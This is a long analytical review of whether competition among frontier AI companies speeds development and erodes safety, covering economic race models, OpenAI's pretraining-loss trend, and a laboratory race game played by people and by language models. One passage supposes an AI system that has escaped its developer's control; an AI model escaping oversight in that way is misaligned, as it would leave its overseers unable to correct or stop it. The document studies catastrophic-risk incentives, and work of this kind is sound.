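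Anthropic's acceleration may have another explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), asks whether Anthropic gained the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, but later. If so, its progress would continue at the new pace without speeding up again. METR saw internal evidence that outsiders have not, which is a reason to give its estimate more weight. But Anthropic removed much of that evidence from the published version, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains plausible.

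A company without competitors would also use its own models for research. Rivalry mainly adds pressure not to hold a new model back from internal work, since competitors will use theirs immediately.

### What economics predicts

Since the 1970s, economists have studied patent races, a similar problem in which companies compete for an invention that only the winner can sell. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on this work, including models by Glenn Loury (1979) and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987).

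A simple version shows why a rival makes a company hurry. Let h be the company's success rate, meaning its chance per year of making the breakthrough if nobody has made it yet, and let R be the combined success rate of its rivals. The winner receives W and each loser receives L. The company discounts future income at a rate r. The value of the race to the company is then

(hW + RL) / (r + h + R)

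and the benefit of raising h slightly, while its rivals keep their speed, is

(W(r + R) − RL) / (r + h + R)²

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, the discount rate is 0.1 a year, and every company has a success rate of 0.5 a year. A company working alone gains about $278 million by raising its success rate by 0.01. If it has one equally fast rival and the loser gets nothing, the gain is $496 million, because the company now risks losing the prize altogether as well as receiving it late.

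The gain is much smaller if the loser can imitate the winner. When the loser gets half as much as the winner, the gain falls to $289 million, barely more than without a rival. When the loser gets just as much, it falls to $83 million, because each company can wait for the other to do the work. The strength of the race therefore depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser, and cheap copying reduces that difference. In Gan's model, companies that publish all their findings at once have no lead to compete for. Real open-weight releases fall well short of that, since developers publish late and keep some research private.

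Models differ on whether each company races harder when it has more rivals. With five equally fast rivals and nothing for the losers, the gain from extra speed is $271 million, slightly less than for a company working alone, because each company is less likely to win. But six companies working separately will on average make the breakthrough much sooner than one. Loury similarly found that each company invests less as the number grows, yet the invention still comes earlier. Gan finds that each developer races harder when there are more of them, provided that the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. These results differ because the models use different assumptions about the prize and the cost of effort, so they can't settle how much difference another AI company would make.

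The gap between competitors may affect the speed of development more than the number of competitors does. In Harris and Vickers' model, companies try hardest when they are level, and the leader tries harder than the follower. This fits the leading AI companies better than it fits a small developer far behind them.

*Competition and Innovation*, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005), compared 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994 and found that innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell. The study used low profit margins as a sign of strong competition and measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often.

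Their explanation again depends on how close the companies are. When two companies are level, strong competition leaves both with low profits, so each has a reason to innovate and get ahead. A company that is far behind can expect competition to take away most of what it would earn by catching up, so it may stop trying. As competition increases, more industries end up with a clear leader and discouraged followers, and innovation falls. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a different pattern in American manufacturing, where the relationship between competition and innovation was mildly negative.

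It is hard to place AI on this curve. OpenAI and Google are nearly level in ability, which suggests that competition pushes them forward. Yet OpenAI's large losses resemble the very low margins at the other end of the curve, where more competition goes with less innovation. Margins are a poor guide here because those losses partly reflect investment in future models. The research supports the claim that close rivals hurry, but not that more competition always means faster progress.

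### How rivalry can slow progress

Competitors often repeat each other's work. Gan assumes that a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. On that assumption, a single project with the pooled chips of three equal companies would advance about 1.7 times as fast as each does separately. This estimate leaves out the benefit of having several teams try different ideas, which could easily outweigh the gain from pooling when nobody knows which method will work.

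Secrecy leads companies to duplicate more of each other's work. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a record of the company's progress, he acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Most companies keep such records private for that reason, so researchers elsewhere may spend months on an approach that a rival has already tried and abandoned.

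Competition for customers can also pull a company away from research. A DeepMind employee told Axios that Google had failed to prioritise AI coding agents while it was defending its search business from ChatGPT. Coding agents later became some of the most useful tools for building AI, so this choice may have slowed Google's research. Serving customers also takes up chips that a company could otherwise use to train new models.

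### Has competition made AI advance faster?

The most striking recent evidence of faster progress comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. For n pieces of text,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

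GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right answer a probability of 37%. At 0.76, the level at which OpenAI says a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, the probability is 47%.

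*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports METR's analysis of OpenAI's results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast. This is surprising because loss should fall by less each year if compute grows at a steady rate and methods stay the same.

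The factor of seven is so high largely because progress was slow in the years before. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and then hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years after GPT-4, scored only slightly better. The pace in 2026 looks much less exceptional when compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

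Catching up after a delay could explain the pattern. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied the research it had accumulated in that time to a larger supply of chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the loss would fall quickly for a while and then return to a slower trend. Data from 2027 should help show whether it does.

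Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) points out that it doesn't measure reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. OpenAI's models therefore improved a great deal during the years when their loss was nearly flat. Mowshowitz also raises technical doubts because OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, which could affect comparisons between older and newer models, and because its test sample is small.

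By contrast, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in October 2026, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of producing a better model. Google did find that AI was automating some parts of that process, although people remained involved.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two accounts may both be accurate. He was discussing a series of models that continued into November, and AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up overall if the work is also getting harder. A company also has reason to sound more ambitious in a newspaper that investors read than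 in a safety report.

Neither company's figures isolate the effect of competition. At the growth rates Bengio and colleagues gave in 2024, better chips and algorithms alone would let a company with no rivals and a fixed budget do the equivalent of 3.5 times as much training each year as the year before. But competition among chip designers and AI researchers may have produced some of these gains. Subtracting all of them from the companies' figures could therefore understate the effect of competition, while subtracting none would overstate it.

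A better test would follow a developer whose budget and methods stayed the same while a close rival appeared or fell away. No developer's history fully meets these conditions, but OpenAI's comes closest, and it gives little support to a simple link between competitive pressure and speed. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between 2023 and 2025, just as Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek were catching up. Competition may have pushed it towards reasoning models instead, where it advanced quickly, but this can't be determined from the loss figures.

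The people making the decisions think that rivalry affects their pace. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They know their own reasons better than outsiders do, but blaming competitors is also a convenient way to explain a choice a company might have made anyway. They claim only that rivalry keeps companies from slowing down, which is easier to believe than that it produced the whole acceleration. That effect could still matter a great deal. In Gan's model, three racing developers make the same progress in 18 months that would take 69 months under a common limit.

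## Why would competing developers take less care?

Whether a company with a rival close behind takes less care depends on what it would gain and what it would risk by doing so. It could instead hire more engineers and buy more chips without cutting its safety work. Researchers have mostly studied this choice with mathematical models in which each competitor does what is best for itself, given what the others do. Economists call the result an equilibrium, and it can leave every competitor worse off than if all of them had been more careful.

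### Trading safety for first place

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI goes into use, so the losers' safety levels have no effect.

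Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can draw level by choosing s − D, and the slightest further cut puts it in front. Its AI would then work with probability s − D, so that is roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth (1 − e)s. The rival therefore holds back if

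s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to D/e, with a maximum of 1, where D is its lead and e is how bad losing is relative to a disaster. Anything higher would tempt the rival to overtake it with an even less safe system. If the lead is 0.3 and losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If losing is only half as bad (e = 0.5), the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%.

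In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gives up safety to stay ahead, so a bigger lead allows more care. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it win the race and make its system very safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who had fallen behind in a laboratory version of an AI race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

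When two teams are exactly level (D = 0), the formula gives the leader a safety level of zero for any e above zero. Even teams that dread a disaster a thousand times more than losing would take no precautions. Because the highest score always wins, a tiny cut in safety turns an even chance of winning into a certainty, so each team keeps cutting its safety below the other's.

Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed the rule so that a better score only improves a competitor's odds. If two competitors have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

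exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's "decisiveness". At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows it approaches Armstrong and colleagues' rule.

For two equally capable competitors, this rule gives a simple answer. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a competitor's chance of winning by mx/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so the gain is emsx/4. The cost is x/2, because half the time it would have won anyway and now has a riskier system. The gain and the cost balance when

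s = 2/(em).

When m = 10, a competitor with a score advantage of 0.1 has a 73% chance of winning. Safety is then 0.2 if losing is as bad as a disaster, and 0.4 if losing is half as bad. If a disaster is at least five times as bad as losing, both competitors take every precaution, even though they are evenly matched.

The danger in a close race depends heavily on how much competitors dislike losing. Few executives would consider a rival's success a fifth as bad as human extinction. But losing would seem worse when compared with a smaller disaster, and a developer that expects its rival to misuse a powerful AI will mind losing much more. Hostility also matters in models of competition between states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that trails a moderately adversarial rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

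### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the risk of disaster depends on what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. With two teams, a maximum of 2 and e = 1, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both teams know both capabilities.

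A team that doesn't know how capable it is gains little from cutting safety, because differences in capability will probably decide the race, but a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take that risk. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from races in which the top two teams are close in capability.

However, more information can also reduce risk. With a maximum of 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they know everyone's. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer except in very decisive races. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, which usually outweighs the extra danger when they learn that they are close.

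These results are relevant to whether AI companies should disclose their progress. OpenAI's publication of its pretraining record could make the race less intense if it showed rivals that they were far behind, or more intense if it showed that they were nearly level.

### A race that unfolds over time

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one choice and then the race ends. Gan instead follows developers month by month through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

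Each developer divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline case, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety. Total compute doubles every six months. The hazard, meaning the chance per month of a disaster that has not happened yet, is

(h + k × v) × exp(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a system as capable as the current one, v is the speed at which capability is rising, and k is the danger that each further step adds. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the baseline share raises S by about 1.03, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

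Developers who slow down know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months exposed to that level's dangers. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge matters about four times as much as the extra exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only increase the danger.

The developers also compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of the period. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning it. A developer that arrives a year before two rivals, who arrive at the same time, has a 55% chance, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

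If three racing developers all finished a month later, H would fall by about 0.083. Each creates a third of the danger, so a developer that delayed alone would lower H by only about 0.028. The delay would also reduce that developer's expected payoff by 0.25% because its income would arrive a month later, and by another 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize. Together these losses also come to about 0.028, which cancels the benefit of the lower H, so the developer has no reason to slow down.

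The same month of delay is much better for the industry as a whole. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies, so one company's delay protects all of them, but that company counts only its own benefit. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the danger that a developer creates but doesn't count. If a common rule slowed everyone equally, each company would get the full reduction of 0.083 and lose only the 0.25%, because nobody's odds of winning would change. The companies would therefore agree to go much slower.

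| Scenario in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race in which each developer counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate developers, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
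| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe compared with the common rule. How much of that gap the contest explains depends on which change comes first. If the prize first stopped depending on speed, the risk would fall by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If each developer first had to count all the hazard it creates, the risk would fall by 42 points, and removing the contest afterwards would account for the remaining 27, or 39%.

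The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, so the share of the gap attributed to each depends on which is counted first. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Gan averages the two orders and attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest and 35% to the hazard externality.

### How much of this is assumed?

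The 75% chance of catastrophe is an input that Gan takes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example provides the three companies, the 18-month takeoff and a risk of about 40% if safety rules are in place. The AI Futures Project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

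Gan sets the model's hazard so that development at full speed produces 75%, and sets the reward for arriving early so that racing developers choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. These choices determine the first row of the table. The method also partly explains the contest's large share of the blame, because Gan attributes to the contest any speed that the other causes cannot explain.

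The 40% figure matters almost as much as the 75%. Gan treats it as the risk that would remain after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, although the AI Futures Project gave it as the risk under a system of safety rules. In Gan's analysis, this assumption determines how much safety researchers learn in a month, and so how much a delay is worth.

With a lower starting risk of 25%, the common rule still reduces the risk, to 3.8%. But the contest accounts for less of the gap, 44% on average, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

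If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, the model no longer fits, because waiting would reduce the risk so little that developers would spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those do not assume a full-speed takeoff. A developer that accepts the survey figures might hurry mainly because it sees little danger in doing so.

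The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49%. Developers would not necessarily slow down in these cases. When Gan shortens the takeoff to 12 months and keeps the original reward for arriving early, developers spend 95% of their compute on research, the most the model allows.

The common rule in the table is also hard to imagine in practice. It cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute for almost six years, while total compute doubles every six months and ends up about 2,900 times as large. By then, 0.06% of compute is more than three times what a racing developer used for research at the start. Customers probably would not pay for so many chips while the models improved so slowly. The rule that allows at most 12 months' delay seems more realistic, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

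Gan's model is also of little use for studying cuts to safety work, because every developer in it always devotes 5% of its compute to safety. In this model, taking less care means only being less willing to wait. Armstrong and colleagues' model is closer to the usual idea of cutting corners, but its numbers aren't based on evidence either.

### What one developer can do alone

If only one of Gan's three developers adopts the common rule's pace, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Most of this drop comes from removing the careful developer's own contribution to the danger, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not reacted.

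The careful developer finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. One company can still make a large difference, because its care lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. But in the model, a company acting for its own benefit would not choose to take that care.

Rivals can also respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. With three developers in Gan's model, this happens when the prize is worth less than three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. When the prize is worth more than that, rivals slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more optimistic in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, a company that convincingly commits to moving slowly and investing in safety leads its competitors to slow down too, and every company can end up better off.

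### Does each extra competitor add danger?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and researchers, divided among competing companies. Each company splits its share between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

They also find that above a critical number of companies, each one expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway. For example, suppose three equal companies compete for a prize worth 100, and there is a 60% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 100. A company that races has a one-in-three chance of the prize if there is no disaster, so its expected payoff is 13 − 60, or −47. If it drops out and the others carry on with the same risk, its expected payoff is −60, so it expects to lose less by racing.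 Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. They may sincerely want rules that slow everyone, including themselves, but have no reason to slow down alone. An executive who exaggerates the danger or expects to make money could behave the same way, so the model does not show that the warnings are sincere.

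In Gan's model, developers race harder when there are more of them, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four.

Armstrong and colleagues also usually find that adding teams raises the risk. With a maximum capability of 2, e = 1 and public information, the risk rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than precautions. With a maximum capability of 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on precautions in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

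Polborn (2025) dissents most clearly, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, though a year later he and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion. In the 2025 model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe. The loosest system determines the danger, so a developer that is stricter than its rivals gives up power without making anyone safer. Every developer therefore matches the loosest one.

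A single developer in this model has nobody to beat and chooses a safe level of power. The danger appears when a second developer enters and falls as more join. If a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, and a system that is 10% more powerful wins with odds of 17 to 1, Polborn's formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. With more rivals, a small increase in power is less likely to beat all of them, so developers gain less from taking the risk. These figures assume that developers settle on the safest equilibrium. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because once one developer is totally reckless, restraint by the others cannot prevent a catastrophe.

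In all of the models, a second competitor adds danger, but the effect of further competitors varies. In Polborn's 2025 model, resources are not limited, and extra developers add danger only if they go further than everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold total resources fixed, which fits an industry short of chips better than one that attracts new money with each entrant. A merger between two of the five or six leading AI companies might therefore reduce the danger less than Gan's numbers suggest, and it could also leave the remaining companies in a closer contest.

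### If safety work didn't slow developers down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team always moves faster by taking fewer precautions. How much this helps depends on how widely capabilities vary. Suppose there are two teams, each knows both teams' capabilities, and each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1). Raising the maximum capability from 1 to 10 then cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to about 10%, because the leader is usually far enough ahead to be careful and still win. If precautions didn't slow teams down, every team would choose complete safety.

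Some safety work probably pays for itself, for example by making a product more reliable, and developers would do that work with or without rivals. The models apply to safety work that doesn't pay for itself, such as delaying the release of a finished system for another two months of testing.

Making safety research more productive does not remove the problem either, because developers can respond by going faster. In Gan's model, a 25% increase in what safety researchers learn each month would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed. But racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cheaper compute even lowers safety if making more powerful systems safe takes enough extra effort.

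Requiring more safety work has a similar limit. If every developer in Gan's model had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe from racing would still be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule on speed. The developers would put the remaining 75% into research and serve no customers. This is possible only because the model leaves out customer revenue. A real company would struggle to survive that way, so developers would probably speed up less than the model predicts.

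### Who pays for a disaster

The models also assume that a disaster harms every competitor equally, whoever causes it. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of such a disaster, however terrible, would not frighten everyone into waiting.

Suppose deployment has a chance p of causing a disaster that costs every company X. Otherwise, the first company to deploy gets W and the other gets L. Going first is then worth (1 − p)W − pX, and coming second is worth (1 − p)L − pX. The difference is

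(1 − p)(W − L).

The cost of the disaster cancels out when a company compares deploying first with deploying second. If the chance of disaster is 90%, a company that would get 100 for being first and nothing for being second is still better off by 10 on average if it deploys first, even if the disaster would be ten times worse.

This argument holds only if the rival will deploy anyway and the chance of disaster stays the same. If one company's restraint makes a disaster even slightly less likely, the size of the loss matters again. In the example, suppose each company would lose 10,000 in a disaster. Holding back is then the better choice if it lowers the chance of disaster from 90% to below 89.9%. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether waiting has any effect on what the rival does.

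Tan's game starts with the race already under way. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of being first. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other. They find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high.

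Liability would make the developer that caused the disaster pay more than its rivals. Tan calculates that in a two-company race, a liability of twice what the disaster costs each company would stop them from deploying at an expected loss. No court could collect it after human extinction. Tan replies that a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the threat of paying for a smaller disaster would also deter deployments that might cause a larger one. This argument is reasonable but limited, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, so raising the liability beyond the point of bankruptcy would not deter it further.

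Many disasters would also mainly harm people outside the industry. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital network might kill many people and cost the developer little. Even a monopolist could be careless in that case, because it would ignore most of the harm. Gan's common rule does not correct for this, since it maximises only the companies' own payoffs. A rule that also counted everyone else's losses might require the companies to go even slower.

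### What second place is worth

A better reward for second place makes companies less hurried and less willing to take risks. A low value of e represents such a reward in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Sharing the prize would have a similar effect. Tan proposes "windfall clauses", under which the winner must give part of its gains to the others, and finds that a large enough share removes the incentive to deploy too early.

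*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that decide whether to release a system now or spend another period testing it in private. The model departs from the usual assumptions in two ways: the first company to release gets a larger share of the market but the second still gets some, and companies can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period, which stops further harm.

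Competition can make companies release too late as well as too early. Suppose two companies' systems rely on similar methods, so if one is unsafe, the other probably is too. If private tests are unreliable, each company can learn more by letting its rival release first and watching what happens. Both may then wait, even if they would earn more in total by releasing now. If private tests are reliable, a company learns little from watching its rival, and both may release too early to gain a larger market share.

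Choi and colleagues find that the effect of competition depends on how likely a system is to be unsafe. When the chance is low, companies may rush. When it is higher, they hold back to learn from each other, and when it is very high, nobody releases early, with or without competition. Tan, by contrast, finds that no danger is great enough to stop the race. The results differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether a company can survive a failure and learn from it.

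Ordinary AI products fit Choi and colleagues' assumptions more closely. Google matched OpenAI's leading model after trailing for months, and a company can withdraw a chatbot that behaves badly. But a developer could not withdraw a system that had escaped its control, and rivals might never catch up with a company that led in recursive self-improvement. The case for expecting extreme carelessness therefore depends on what developers believe about future systems. A company that expects to catch up after losing has much less reason to take risks than one that believes it never could.

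## What happened to care in experiments and in earlier races?

A model shows only what follows from its assumptions about how competitors behave. Experiments and earlier races give some evidence of how people actually behave, although none of it comes from companies building very powerful AI.

### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports the closest thing to a direct test. They recruited volunteers online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

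Unsafe moves also paid more. If the opponent moved safely, a player earned 2.4 points for an unsafe move and 1 for a safe one. If the opponent moved unsafely, the player earned 2 points for an unsafe move and 0.6 for a safe one. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, or 50 in a tie. Each point was worth 2p.

Players who moved unsafely risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings if they won. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had moved unsafely. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had moved unsafely in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

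For a race of nine rounds, these rules give a player the following expected earnings in points:

| Player's moves and rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe move, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always safe, rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, two players who always make unsafe moves do much worse than two who always make safe ones. But one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never makes any, so even a cautious player has a reason to make a few.

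Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. In 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round onwards, players chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their appetite for risk made no detectable difference. At the 90% level, a winner who played this way had about an even chance of losing everything, though the prize was worth only £2.

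Unsafe play was more common, at 64%, when the maximum risk was 10%. This is weak evidence that players responded to risk as expected. Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk. In regressions that account for players' backgrounds, the difference in unsafe play is too small to distinguish from chance.

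After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory findings deserve less trust than successful predictions, because researchers can look at many patterns and report only the ones that stand out. If they tested 20 relationships that did not exist, about one would still appear significant at the usual 5% level. Exploratory findings are mainly useful as hypotheses for the next experiment to test.

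The better supported of the two main patterns is that players responded to each other's moves. In the most detailed regression, a player with a 50% chance of moving unsafely after a rival's safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one. A link this strong would rarely arise by chance alone (p = 0.002), and it fits other repeated games, in which people also tend to copy their partner's last move. But in the kind of regression that Domingos and Han preregistered, the 65% falls to 57%, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

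The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is much weaker. Domingos and Han included race position in four versions of their main regression, and it was significant by itself in only one (p = 0.048). That result applied to players in pairs where both had just moved safely. Among players who had just moved unsafely against a safe rival, those who were ahead were slightly more likely than those behind to move unsafely again.

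The rules could also produce this pattern even if players had no fear of losing. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher pay for unsafe moves without risking one. A company that is behind in AI does face that risk, because its system can fail whether or not a rival's is better.

The experiment also cannot show that competition reduces care, because every player had a rival. Testing that would require a group of players who developed the same technology alone.

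The risk was also private, because a setback meant that the winner lost everything and the loser lost nothing. The theory is mostly about disasters that harm everyone. People might take less care when others bear part of the harm, as the economic models predict, or more care because they don't want to hurt anyone. This game can't distinguish between the two.

### Language models in the same game

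Domingos and Han later joined a team that gave the same game to AI systems. The team's paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, respectively, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 83% of the time. The human players chose it 56% of the time.

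Each model was also much more uniform than the human players. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races by their sequence of moves, they found 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Claude Opus 5 did respond to risk, moving unsafely in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its play was closer than people's to the predictions of a mathematical model in which the most profitable strategies spread. That model predicts about 98% unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% at 90%.

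Pham and colleagues told some models how bold the executive they were playing was, on a six-level scale from cautious to bold. Going from the most cautious level to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the instructions had such a large effect, a model's score in this game is weak evidence of how safe it is in general.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

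These results do not show how executives behave. They would matter more if companies let AI agents decide when to skip a test or release a product. Several rivals might then use the same model, and its tendencies would affect decisions at all of them at once.

### Role-playing exercises

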